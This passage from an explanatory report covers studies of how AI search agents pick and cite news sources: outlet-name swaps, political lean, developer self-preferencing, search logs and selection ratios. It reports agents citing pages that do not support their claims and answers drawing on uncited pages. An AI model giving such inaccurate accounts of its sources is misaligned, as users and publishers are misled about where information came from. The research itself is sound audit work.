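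The choice of task matters, as OpenAI's models showed no favoritism in *Value Leakage* (2026). That study gave models the same post with different companies tagged and asked how likely language models were to lead to human-level AI by 2035. Tagging OpenAI did not change the estimates of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

Neither study involved searching, so neither shows whether agents favor their developers' websites. The most direct evidence on that concerns Google. The shift toward YouTube that Grossman and colleagues found was larger in AI Overviews than in Gemini, and AI Overviews also cited google.com more often than ordinary search did. But Grossman and colleagues used Gemini's API, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that YouTube was 44.4 percentage points more likely to appear in an API answer than in one from the Gemini website. Gemini's preference for YouTube may therefore be much weaker,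 or absent, in the version most people use.

The largest figures come from marketing companies. *Is Google stealing your clicks in AI Mode?* (Deda, 2026) covers 1.32 million citations in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Deda counted them for SE Ranking, which sells tools for tracking such citations. Google.com received 17.4% of the citations in February 2026, up from 5.7% in June 2025. Its share was 53% for travel and 5% for finance. Profound, a rival company, also found rapid growth but ranked google.com second rather than first, according to Search Engine Land's *Google is AI Mode’s No. 2 most-cited domain*.

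These counts do not measure a preference for Google's content over equally good content elsewhere. In Deda's data, 59% of the Google links opened another page of search results and 36% opened business profiles, which show details such as a shop's hours and reviews. The links keep users on Google's site, which benefits it commercially, but most of them don't replace a newspaper's article with one by Google.

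Grok's links to X are similarly hard to interpret. xAI and X are part of the same business, and the Grok 4.2 prompt lists several tools for searching X but only one for searching the web. The many X citations in *ShareChat* may simply reflect those tools. They may also reflect the questions in that dataset. Ahrefs, another marketing company, found that Grok cited Reddit most often for a broad set of US queries, with 16.3% of citations to the top sources.

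## Same text under a different outlet's name, 2025 to early 2026

In a label swap, the auditor keeps an article's text the same and changes only the outlet it appears to come from, just as hiring audits kept the résumé and changed the applicant's name. This separates the effect of the outlet's name from that of the article. Counting links cannot show whether a model passes over right-leaning outlets because of their names, their articles or something else.

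### Two articles, two names, two orders

Suppose an auditor has two articles about Larkton's minimum wage, article A from the Courier and article B from the Heartland Record, and asks a model to cite one of them. Models often favor an item because of its place in the list, so the auditor has to swap the order as well as the outlet names, which makes four versions of the prompt. The table shows hypothetical results from 100 runs of each version.

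| Name on A | Name on B | Shown first | Runs citing A | Runs citing the article with the Courier's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | Record | A | 80 | 80 |
| Courier | Record | B | 60 | 60 |
| Record | Courier | A | 50 | 50 |
| Record | Courier | B | 30 | 70 |

The article with the Courier's name wins 260 of the 400 runs, or 65%. Each article carries that name equally often, and in each position equally often, so neither the text nor the order can explain the excess over 50%. Article A wins 55% of the runs across both labels, and the article shown first wins 60%. An auditor who ran only the first version would have reported that the model chose the Courier 80% of the time.

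The text can reveal the outlet, for instance by mentioning an interview with "the Courier". *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), a later study of agents that do their own searching, therefore removes outlets' names from titles and extracts before swapping the labels.

### Political lean in citations

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, used label swaps to study political news. They took 1,340 pairs of 2024 articles from AllSides, which collects coverage of the same event from across the political spectrum. Each pair had one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. GPT-4o wrote a neutral question that both articles in a pair could answer. Five models then answered the questions from passages of about 90 words each and were told to cite exactly one. The researchers ran every pair in both orders. Human raters checked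 50 pairs and judged the two passages equally relevant in 94% of them.

The researchers summarized the results with a citation preference index:

CPI = 100 × (L − R) / (L + R)

Here L and R are the numbers of citations to left-leaning and right-leaning articles. The index is 0 for an even split and 100 if the model cites only left-leaning articles. They measured it with the outlets' real names, no names, and the two names swapped.

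| Model | Real names | No names | Swapped names | Effect of name | Effect of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.81 | 2.08 | −0.74 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 9.15 | 5.12 | 2.70 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.69 | 1.40 | −4.72 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.97 | 1.21 | −2.75 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.64 | 4.10 | −3.28 | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The last two columns are calculated from the scores with real and swapped names. A left-leaning name and a left-leaning text push the index in the same direction when the names are real, but in opposite directions after the swap. Half the difference between the two scores therefore estimates the effect of the name, and their average estimates the effect of the text. The estimates for text are close to the models' scores with no names, which supports the method.

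The paper's title holds for four of the five models, though only narrowly for GPT-4o mini. For the fifth, GPT-4o, the text had the larger effect. All the effects are fairly small. The highest score, 10.64, corresponds to about 55 left-leaning citations for every 45 right-leaning ones.

The name may matter partly because the passages reveal little about an outlet's politics. GPT-4o correctly identified a passage's political lean 64% of the time from the text alone, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name alone. Full articles might have given it more evidence.

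Dai and colleagues also ran the pairs through six conventional ranking programs, which score a text by how well it matches the question. The index for these programs stayed between about −3 and +3 and changed little when the names changed. The language models' lean was therefore not just a result of left-leaning articles matching the questions better.

The wording of the question had a much larger effect than the outlet's name. In another test, GPT-4o wrote one question from the left-leaning article alone and another from the right-leaning one. Switching from the left-leaning question to the right-leaning one changed the index by 31 to 50 points, depending on the model, while swapping the names on neutral questions changed it by 6 to 14. This comparison exaggerates the effect of slant, because a question written from one article will fit that article better regardless of slant. But people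 do ask slanted questions, and the wording may then matter more than the outlet's name.

The researchers write that the source still had the most influence when questions were slanted, but their figures are more mixed. On right-leaning questions, GPT-4o mini and Llama cited right-leaning articles less often after the name swap, so they must have favored the right-leaning outlets' names. These two models may match the outlet to the question instead of always preferring the same outlets.

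### Stated and revealed preferences

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's answer about which outlets it trusts predicts which ones it chooses. If it does, an auditor could ask the model instead of doing all these runs. The study covered twelve models from six companies, including GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and open models with up to 14.7 billion parameters.

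To measure stated preferences, the researchers gave a model the names of two outlets and asked which had higher journalistic standards. To measure revealed preferences, they showed it two articles on the same topic, each labeled with an outlet's name, and asked which it would publish. ChatGPT had written 25 pairs of these articles, with equivalent content in each pair. The researchers did the same with academic journals and online shops. A source's preference percentage is the share of its comparisons it wins, so 50% means the model neither favors nor avoids it.

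The table shows the standard deviation of these percentages for some of the models. A higher number means stronger preferences.

| Model | News, stated | News, revealed | Shops, stated | Shops, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 | 27.9 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 29.2 | 21.0 | 24.3 | 3.7 |
| Phi-4 | 29.2 | 19.6 | 28.1 | 20.2 |
| Ministral 8B | 28.5 | 16.9 | 28.8 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.7 | 10.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

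If a model had a strict ranking of outlets and always picked the higher one, the percentages would run evenly from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 29. The first four models come very close to that when asked about news outlets. Given actual articles, they still favor some names, but much less consistently. Ministral has an almost strict ranking of online shops when asked for one, but practically ignores the shop when it chooses a product.

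How a model is tested can change the order of its preferences as well as their strength. GPT-4.1 Mini favored news sources with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but favored those with more when choosing between articles. Khan and colleagues conclude that an audit has to test a model under conditions close to its real use, rather than just ask it which sources it trusts.

Revealed preferences also depend on the subject. A paper labeled as coming from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) won 96% of its comparisons when it was about health and 19% when it was about computer vision. The electronics retailer Best Buy won 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. A sensible person would use those names in roughly the same way. Because of this variation, a single score for how much a model trusts a source can mislead. The pattern was weaker for news outlets, perhaps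 because most of them cover many subjects.

The form of an outlet's name also affects how often a model prefers it. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it was given the name, but only 53% of the time when given the X handle, @apfactcheck, and 51% when given the X account's address. The organization's website address did not cause the same drop. An outlet could therefore lose an advantage if the search tool returns its X post instead of its article. Khan and colleagues also warn that impostors could exploit handles and addresses that resemble a trusted name.

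### Real articles with the names hidden, shown and swapped

Articles written by ChatGPT may give a model little to judge besides the outlet's name, so the researchers repeated the test with real news. They collected 3,855 events from AllSides, each with one article from the left, one from the center and one from the right. The model had to choose which of the three to publish, based on journalistic standards.

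Showing the outlets' names changed the models' choices substantially, and swapping the names changed them again. The models chose right-leaning articles much more often when the articles appeared under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. The larger models generally favored those outlets' names, while the smaller ones chose fairly evenly. The text also affected the choices, since the models chose right-leaning articles less often even when they saw no names. Showing the names widened that gap.

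The researchers told the models not to be "swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources" and to judge only the article. This barely reduced the bias and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. Dai and colleagues had earlier tried two other instructions, one of which asked the model to analyze each passage's political bias before answering, and they also found that the lean to the left grew in nearly all cases.

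Models respond to instructions about sources when they are told what to look for. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Nano to choose between sellers on Amazon, it picked the cheapest 48.4% of the time, and 70% after they told it to prioritize price. Prices are numbers on the page that the model can compare. A preference for a name is harder to set aside, possibly because the model can't see from the prompt how much the name has influenced it.

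It is unclear where these preferences come from. Models may learn to connect certain outlets with good journalism because the two are often mentioned together in training text. To test this, the researchers counted documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of such text. The counts did not match the rankings. Fox News appeared with the phrase often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often but ranked high. This rules out only a very simple explanation, because the counts did not distinguish documents that praise an outlet's standards from those that attack them.

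Later training has some influence on these preferences. DeepSeek made one of the twelve models by training Llama 3.1 8B further on the output of its own R1 model. That model's revealed preferences among news outlets had a standard deviation of 4.1, compared with 19.0 for Meta's own version.

### When sources contradict each other

In the experiments above, both articles could be true, but an agent also has to choose when its sources disagree about a fact. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied this in *Whose Facts Win?* with 13 open models from four families. They invented the facts and the sources so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge of either. In one example, a civil registry gives a fictional woman's birth year as 1987 and a social media user gives it as 1986.

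They first measured how likely the model was to choose each answer with no sources attached, then added the sources and measured again:

Source preference = P(answer, with sources) − P(answer, without sources)

If the probability of choosing 1987 rises from 48% to 63%, the preference for the registry over the user is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 48% corrects for any tendency to choose 1987 for some other reason. The researchers averaged this difference over 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts, each in both orders.

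Every model favored information with a source over information marked as having no source. Overall, government agencies ranked highest, followed by newspapers, then named individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

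Repetition could reverse this ranking. Schuster and colleagues paired a government agency's answer with one from social media and strengthened the social media side in three ways. The table shows the average shift in the models' preferences.

| Support for the social media answer | Change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points |
| The same table twice from one user | 30.0 points |
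| One table that names two users | 6.2 points |

All the models came to favor the social media answer with either kind of repeated table, but they still favored the government answer when a single table named two users. Repeating the text therefore had far more effect than naming a second user. Telling the models that repetition should not influence them weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Additional training worked better and, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition in one small model by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of its original source preferences.

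Agents are likely to meet this problem because news sites copy one another. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) linked 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 articles from 2017 to 2019 to a near-copy at another outlet. They then showed four models false claims about invented people. Microsoft's Phi-4 accepted 21% of the claims when shown one report and 90% when shown three identical reports under different outlets' names. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, the rise from 64% to 76% could have been due to chance. When a note identified all three reports as reprints of one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, while Phi-4 still accepted 82%. A capable model can apparently discount copies when they are labelled as copies, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at discounting rewrites. It accepted 36% of the claims when the note identified three differently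 worded reports as versions of one story.

Schuster and colleagues also compared stated and revealed preferences. In 139 of 195 combinations of a model and a pair of source types, the stated preference was in the same direction as the revealed one but stronger. In 38, the two pointed in opposite directions. This fits the earlier finding that a model's stated ranking usually exaggerates its behavior and sometimes contradicts it.

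### What this means for the claim that models prefer left-leaning content

Earlier studies had inferred a preference from citations alone. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) gave models ten outlets to cite from and found that ChatGPT and Claude mostly chose The Washington Post, The New York Times and CNN, and rarely the Washington Examiner, the New York Post or Fox News. The models could have based their choices on the outlets' articles, politics or reputations.

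The label swaps show that much of the models' preference depends on the outlet's name. Models favor a conservative article more when it carries The New York Times's name, which would not happen if they were selecting only for liberal arguments. But the text also has some effect, and for GPT-4o it mattered more than the name, so the claim about content is exaggerated rather than false.

Models may prefer left-leaning outlets' names for reasons other than politics. Centrist outlets also ranked high in Khan and colleagues' tests, and the models in *Whose Facts Win?* ranked invented sources by type even though those sources had no known politics. Both results fit a preference for established institutions, which could look political because left- and right-leaning outlets differ in their reliability ratings. Swapping the names of two outlets with similar ratings but different politics would be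 a better test, though it wouldn't show whether the model's trust is justified.

The preference also looks too weak to explain the liberal lean in citation counts by itself. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o cited left-leaning articles about 1.2 times as often as right-leaning ones. In Yang's data from real conversations, the ratio for OpenAI's models was nearly 50. The two studies classified outlets differently, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Either the search results contained few right-leaning outlets, or models have much stronger preferences when they choose freely from a long list.

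### Forced choices and older models

All three main studies made the model choose between items that the researchers supplied. A real agent can cite both articles or neither, and a small preference may disappear when it has room for both. Schuster and colleagues checked part of this by adding the option "Can't be answered". Most models still usually chose one of the items, and 11 of the 13 ranked the four kinds of source as before. The prompts may also have encouraged the models to rely on reputation. Khan and colleagues told the models to act as experienced news editors and judge "journalistic standards", an instruction that someone asking an agent about the minimum wage doesn't give. An editor might reasonably consider who published an article.

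Most of the models were small, and all of them are now old. Larger models tended to have stronger preferences in both Dai and colleagues' and Khan and colleagues' results, so the largest current models could be more biased than these, though they could also be better at judging the text. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) provides some evidence from newer models, although it used authors' names instead of news outlets. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing quality of four of Popov's own texts from 0 to 10, with filenames such as "Document_from_Chen" and "Document_from_Claude". Each model scored each combination of text and filename 152 times.

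The label changed the scores all three models gave, typically by 0.1 to 0.2 points on average. Effects on individual texts were larger and varied from text to text. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored one text 0.56 points lower under Claude's name than under rival models' names, and another 0.75 points higher. An auditor who tested only one article could have concluded either that Claude's name lowered scores or that it raised them.

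The effect of a label also depended on how the text reached the model. In a small test with one text, Popov found that Claude's name raised Sonnet's score by 0.69 points when the text arrived through an API. The name made almost no difference when another Claude model passed the text along, and it lowered the score by 0.28 points when Sonnet read the text from an uploaded file. Label effects measured with a bare prompt may therefore not apply to an agent that reads pages through a search tool.

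None of the three main studies let the model search. An agent that favors the Courier might add its name to a query, or open its page and skip the Record's, which would exclude the Record's article before the agent chose what to cite.

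## Reading agents' search logs, 2026

A query log records the steps that the label-swap experiments left out, starting with the agent's searches. The simplest logs list only those searches and their times. Fuller logs also include the user's prompt, the results in the order the search tool returned them, the pages the agent opened, and the pages it cited.

### Four ways to obtain a log

The operator of a search service sees every query that agents send to it and can share the record. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 14.44 million requests that agents sent to DeepResearchGym, an open search service, between June and December 2025. For each request, the service saved the query, the time, an anonymized IP address and the number of pages the agent wanted. It did not record which model wrote the query, what the user had asked or what the agent answered. The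 requests came from only 558 IP addresses, an average of nearly 26,000 per address, so many of the requests were probably from researchers running automated tests.

A researcher can instead run an open agent, whose model anyone can download, and save everything that passes between the model and the search tool. In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) did this for about 205,000 questions from existing collections, saving each query, the results, the agent's written reasoning and its final answer. They left out commercial agents because those hide the intermediate steps.

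Commercial developers reveal some of those steps through their APIs. Amani and colleagues used these APIs to collect queries and results from four companies' models, and citations from all but DeepSeek's. But a model can cite very different sources through the API than in the product, as ChatGPT did for the shopping questions sent to both versions.

Researchers have to get records of the products themselves from users. Under Article 15(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, people can demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Amani and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked them to request and donate their chatbot histories. They received 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek.

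The donated files included searches as well as messages, but each company decides what its export contains, and DeepSeek's leaves out the text of the queries. Privacy also makes the research hard to check. Amani and colleagues cannot publish the conversations and will delete them within three years, but Ning and colleagues have released an anonymized version of their log.

### European rules on researcher access

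European law will soon provide another route, at least for ChatGPT. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* that Google and Bing are the only other search engines with this status.

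Article 40(12) of the DSA gives researchers access to data that is already publicly accessible on the service, and Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request internal data to study "systemic risks". These include risks to media pluralism, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that OpenAI should therefore have to assess how ChatGPT's citations affect publishers. Anyone who wants ChatGPT's query logs will probably have to use Article 40(4), since most conversations are private.

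It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. The designation is based on its search function, but ChatGPT often answers without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the rest of the chatbot might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If it doesn't, researchers may be unable to study what determines whether ChatGPT searches for sources at all.

Access may also be slow. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes one of the first requests for data under Article 40(4), on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at Google's AI summary. The rule took effect 20 months late, and the nonprofit had to send its request to a German regulator for assessment.

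### Where the words in a query come from

Ning and colleagues used their log to examine whether agents take search terms from pages they have already found. If they do, an outlet that appears in the first search can influence what the second one returns. The researchers calculated

Term adoption rate = new words that appear in earlier results / all new words in the query

If an agent searches for "Larkton minimum wage employment effect" and then for "Larkton restaurant closures minimum wage", the new words are "restaurant" and "closures". If the pages from the first search contain "restaurant" but not "closures", the rate is 50%. The log didn't include the results, but DeepResearchGym searches a fixed copy of the web, so Ning and colleagues could recover them by rerunning the queries.

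The average rate was 54%, and it depended on how the agent changed its query.

| Change from the previous query | Share of steps | Term adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower | 22% | 78% |
| Broader | 9% | 53% |
| Different aspect of the topic | 37% | 70% |
| Same or nearly the same | 32% | 21% |

A step with no new words counts as 0%, which lowers the average because agents often repeat a query exactly. Without the repeats and near-repeats in the last row, the average would be about 70%.

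However, a match doesn't prove that the agent took the word from a page, as Ning and colleagues acknowledge. Pages about the minimum wage contain many words that an agent would use anyway, and a search that returns more pages will produce more matches by chance. The word may also have come from the user's prompt, which this log doesn't include.

In the donated conversations, which do include prompts, Amani and colleagues found that new words in ChatGPT's and Claude's later queries came mainly from the conversation and few came from search results. Only Grok took a meaningful share of its new words from results. The 54% figure therefore probably overstates how much early results steer later searches, at least for ChatGPT and Claude.

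Pezzuti and colleagues found that open agents tend to replace a query with a very different one or go back to one they have already tried. One agent searched 186 times for a single question. Adding a second program to improve the ranking of the results hardly changed these habits, which suggests that they came from the models. But the models were small, with three to seven billion parameters, and commercial agents may behave differently.

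Repeated queries complicate any count of search results. In Ning and colleagues' data, when a query nearly repeated the previous one, the pages returned overlapped by 78% on average. An outlet could therefore appear ten times in the log for one question because the agent had run almost the same search ten times.

### How a user's wrong guess affects the search

A log can also show at which step an agent goes wrong. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested how a user's mistaken belief affects each step. They invented small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so the models could not know the answers from training. One question was who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". In some runs, the user added a wrong guess: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?"

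The agent could search, open documents and then answer, using at most eight tool calls. Xiao and Yu recorded whether the search returned any document supporting the right answer, whether the agent opened one, and whether its answer was correct. The table shows how many percentage points each rate fell when the user included the wrong guess.

| Model | Search returned contrary evidence | Agent opened it | Correct answer |
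|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0 | 42.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 9.5 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 21.5 |
| GLM-5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 21.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 15.2 |

The two GPT models went wrong mostly in their searches. Luna's queries tended to repeat the name the user guessed, and its results more often favored the wrong answer. Qwen usually received contrary evidence but opened it much less often. GLM and Haiku opened it about as often as before but still gave more wrong answers. The guess had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

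The right remedy therefore depends on the model. Xiao and Yu told the agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. Qwen then opened contrary evidence more often, and its accuracy rose by 23 points. GLM's accuracy rose by 30 points, although it opened hardly any more contrary evidence. MiniMax opened more contrary evidence, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

Errors at the search step are a particular problem for source audits. If a user in Larkton says that the wage rise must have destroyed jobs, the agent might use search terms that mainly return outlets that agree. An auditor who only compared the agent's citations with its search results would miss this.

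The experiment doesn't show how often this happens on the real web. The documents were typically 17 or 18 words long and didn't come from real outlets. The search tool matched keywords, so including the suggested name in a query directly affected the results. A commercial search engine that also matches by meaning might return both sides.

### How often agents search in real use

Agents searched at very different rates in the donated conversations and in response to the 1,000 prompts that Amani and colleagues sent to each company's API. The third column below is calculated from their totals.

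| Platform | Donors | Replies that used search | API prompts that led to a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 310 | 6.1% | 140 of 1,000 |
| Grok | 100 | 5.6% | 766 of 1,000 |
| DeepSeek | 101 | 4.8% | 584 of 1,000 |
| Claude | 102 | 2.6% | 825 of 1,000 |

Claude searched least often in the donated conversations and most often in the API test, while OpenAI's models did the reverse. This is probably partly because their users asked different questions. Programming sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow were among the most common in Claude's results, so many of its donors were probably programmers, and agents seldom search when asked about programming. Searching also became more common over time on all four platforms, so the figures from donated conversations also depend on when the donors used the chatbots.

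The API test doesn't show how often ChatGPT would search. The 1,000 prompts came from donated ChatGPT conversations, and ChatGPT had originally searched in response to half of them. Through the API, GPT-5.3-chat searched in response to only 140. ChatGPT may give its model stronger instructions to search, earlier models may have searched more readily, or some users may have turned search on themselves.

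The instruction swap between OpenAI models also included a third model, GPT-4.1-mini. The table shows how many of the 1,000 prompts led to a search.

| Model | GPT-5.3-chat's instructions | GPT-4.1-mini's instructions | o4-mini's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

Changing the instructions altered the number of prompts for which a model ran searches by at most 162, while switching between GPT-5.3-chat and o4-mini altered it by at least 338. o4-mini's instructions include the line "Err on the side of over-browsing", but GPT-5.3-chat still ran searches for only 169 prompts with those instructions. The experiment covered only OpenAI's models, so it can't show why Claude ran searches for 685 more prompts than GPT-5.3-chat.

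Searching didn't always improve the answers. On the prompts where Claude had chosen to search, its answers scored 3.29 out of 5 for factual accuracy with search and 3.41 without it. The other three models scored higher with search. Another language model gave these scores, and in a small check only 67% of them were within one point of the typical human rating, so a difference as small as Claude's means little.

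### Which sites come back and which ones agents cite

The search results varied as much as the decision to search did. Only Claude's results lacked Reddit and YouTube, and only DeepSeek's prominently featured Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping site. The most common sites still differed between companies when every model received the same prompts, so users' interests can't fully explain the differences. However, the agents wrote their own queries, so the search tools didn't receive identical requests.

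The log shows that Claude's search tool never returned Reddit pages, so Claude could hardly have cited them, regardless of how it would have rated them. A count of citations alone wouldn't reveal this. The log doesn't show why the pages were missing. Claude's search provider may have left Reddit out, or Reddit may have blocked the provider.

Citation rates also varied widely, both between platforms and between products and APIs.

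| Platform | Results per answer | Citations per answer | Citation rate, product | Citation rate, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 28.4 | 4.0 | 13.3% | 10.6% |
| Claude | 16.6 | 3.5 | 19.9% | 39.7% |
| Grok | 40.7 | 0.7 | 1.8% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek | 14.4 | 4.9 | 34.1% | not available |

An agent can have a low rate because it receives many results, even if it doesn't cite few pages. ChatGPT and DeepSeek cited similar numbers of pages per answer, but ChatGPT's rate was much lower because it received twice as many results. Appearing in ChatGPT's results is therefore worth less to a publisher than appearing in DeepSeek's, because each page is less likely to be cited.

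Grok's rate was 14 times as high through the API as in the donated conversations. The prompts and model versions also differed, so the type of access may not be the cause. Amani and colleagues could count only the citations in each company's exported files, so if xAI's files omit links that users saw, the true rate for the product is higher than 1.8%.

To measure how much agents rely on pages they don't cite, Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and had a language model look for support for each claim, first in the cited pages and then in the results the agent had received but not cited. Across the products and APIs, 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by uncited results. A further 15% to 20% or more had no support in any of the pages.

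These figures are only a rough guide to uncited use. The method can credit an uncited page for a fact the model already knew from training, and it misses an uncited page that helped with a claim if a cited page supports the same claim. The checking is also uncertain. In a test on 30 examples, the language model that did the checking agreed with the majority of three human judges 93% of the time, but the judges agreed with one another only 78% of the time.

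Agents can also cite pages that contributed nothing to their answers. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked the links in research reports by 14 models. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, between 39% and 77% of the claims matched the page cited for them. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some the model may not have meant it to cover.

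### Separating the search tool from the model

With a log of results and citations, an auditor can estimate where an outlet gained its advantage:

Selection ratio = outlet's share of citations / outlet's share of results

In a hypothetical log with 1,000 results and 200 citations, the Larkton Courier accounts for 5% of the results and 15% of the citations, while the Federal Ledger accounts for 30% of both.

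| Outlet | Results | Citations | Outlet's citation rate | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 50 | 30 | 60% | 3 |
| Ledger | 300 | 60 | 20% | 1 |
| All outlets | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 1 |

The Ledger has twice as many citations as the Courier, but its ratio of 1 means that the model cited it no more readily than the average result. It was cited often because the search tool or the agent's queries made it appear often in the results. The Courier's ratio of 3 suggests that the model favored it when choosing which results to cite.

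The selection ratio also equals the outlet's citation rate divided by the agent's overall citation rate, which for the Courier is 60% / 20%. DeepSeek cited 34.1% of its results, so no outlet could have a ratio above about 2.9, even if DeepSeek cited it every time it appeared. ChatGPT cited 13.3%, so an outlet's ratio could reach 7.5. Ratios therefore aren't comparable between agents with very different citation rates.

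An odds ratio avoids the ceiling. The Courier has 30 cited results and 20 uncited ones, and all other outlets together have 170 cited and 780 uncited. Dividing 30/20 by 170/780 gives 6.9, so the odds of a citation were about seven times as high for a Courier page as for a page from another outlet.

The counting rules can also change the result. An auditor should count each page once per question, because repeated queries would otherwise inflate the counts for outlets that reappear in the results. The auditor should separately count citations to pages that weren't in the search results. The donated ChatGPT answers contained 8,930 of these, about 5% of their citations, and Wikipedia was by far the most common site. Including them would make the model seem to select Wikipedia from its search results more often than it did.

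Mixing different kinds of questions can make an agent seem to prefer a site when it doesn't. Suppose an agent cites 40% of the results for health questions and 10% for news questions, with equal numbers of results for each. Its overall rate is 25%. If a medical site appears only for health questions and is cited at the average rate for them, the ratio of its citation rate to the overall rate would be 40/25, or 1.6. To correct this, the auditor can add up the citations the site would get at the average rate for each question it appears in, then compare the total with its actual citations.

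Even a carefully calculated ratio of 3 doesn't prove that the model prefers the outlet's name, because the Courier's pages may be more relevant. Amani and colleagues found that cited pages tended to come from more popular websites than the search results as a whole did, but popular sites may publish more useful pages.

The Courier may also appear higher in the results, and position can affect both what an agent cites and what it believes. In a separate experiment, Xiao and Yu swapped two documents at the top of the results, one supporting the right answer and the other a wrong one. Nine of the ten models chose the wrong answer more often when its document came first, by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points. *Source Preference in the Wild*, the October 2026 study of agents that do their own searching, controls for both relevance and position.

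Uncited use distorts the ratio in the other direction. If an agent takes its facts from the Heartland Record without linking to it, the Record's ratio will be low even though users are reading its reporting. Counting the claims each page supports, instead of citations, would help, but several outlets often publish the same fact, and the auditor can't tell which one the agent relied on.

A ratio of 1 does not show whether the search tool or the agent's query is responsible for a source's share of the results. When Grok searched for Musk's posts, for instance, the query determined whose views came back. To separate the two effects, an auditor could send neutral queries about the same subjects to the same search tool. If the Ledger still supplied 30% of the results, its advantage would come mainly from the tool, but if its share fell to 10%, most of the advantage would come from the agent's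 wording.

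## Source preference when agents do their own searching, October 2026

*Source Preference in the Wild*, by Jonghyun Song and colleagues at Seoul National University, lets agents write their own queries and choose from live search results, whereas the label-swap experiments supplied the articles. It also controls for the relevance and position of search results, which a selection ratio does not account for.

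### Twelve models and 4,822 requests

Song and colleagues tested 12 models, none from Anthropic, ranging from Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model handled 1,500 requests for products, 786 for accommodation, and 2,536 for research papers. One product request was for a machine-washable *Star Wars* shirt in baby blue for under $50.

The agent wrote a query and received up to ten results, each with a title, a short extract and a URL. It could select any number of results or search again, up to three searches in all. It could not open the pages.

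Another language model, the judge, then decided which of the user's requirements each result met. It was given the title and extract but not the URL, and the researchers removed source names from the text, so a website's reputation could hardly affect the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with human annotators on 85% to 89% of requirements, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

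### Matched pairs and rotated lists

The researchers paired results that came from different sources, appeared in the same list, and met exactly the same requirements, not just the same number of them. For example, they would not pair a washable shirt that costs too much with a cheap one that isn't washable, because each meets a different requirement.

They then showed the agent every list in every rotation, so that each item appeared once in each position. With three items, that takes three runs:

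| Run | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walmart | eBay | Etsy |
| 2 | eBay | Etsy | Walmart |
| 3 | Etsy | Walmart | eBay |

To compare Walmart with eBay in first place, the auditor checks whether the agent selected Walmart's item in run 1 and eBay's in run 2. The second-place comparison uses run 3 for Walmart and run 1 for eBay, and the third-place comparison uses run 2 for Walmart and run 3 for eBay. Any advantage of a position therefore helps both items equally.

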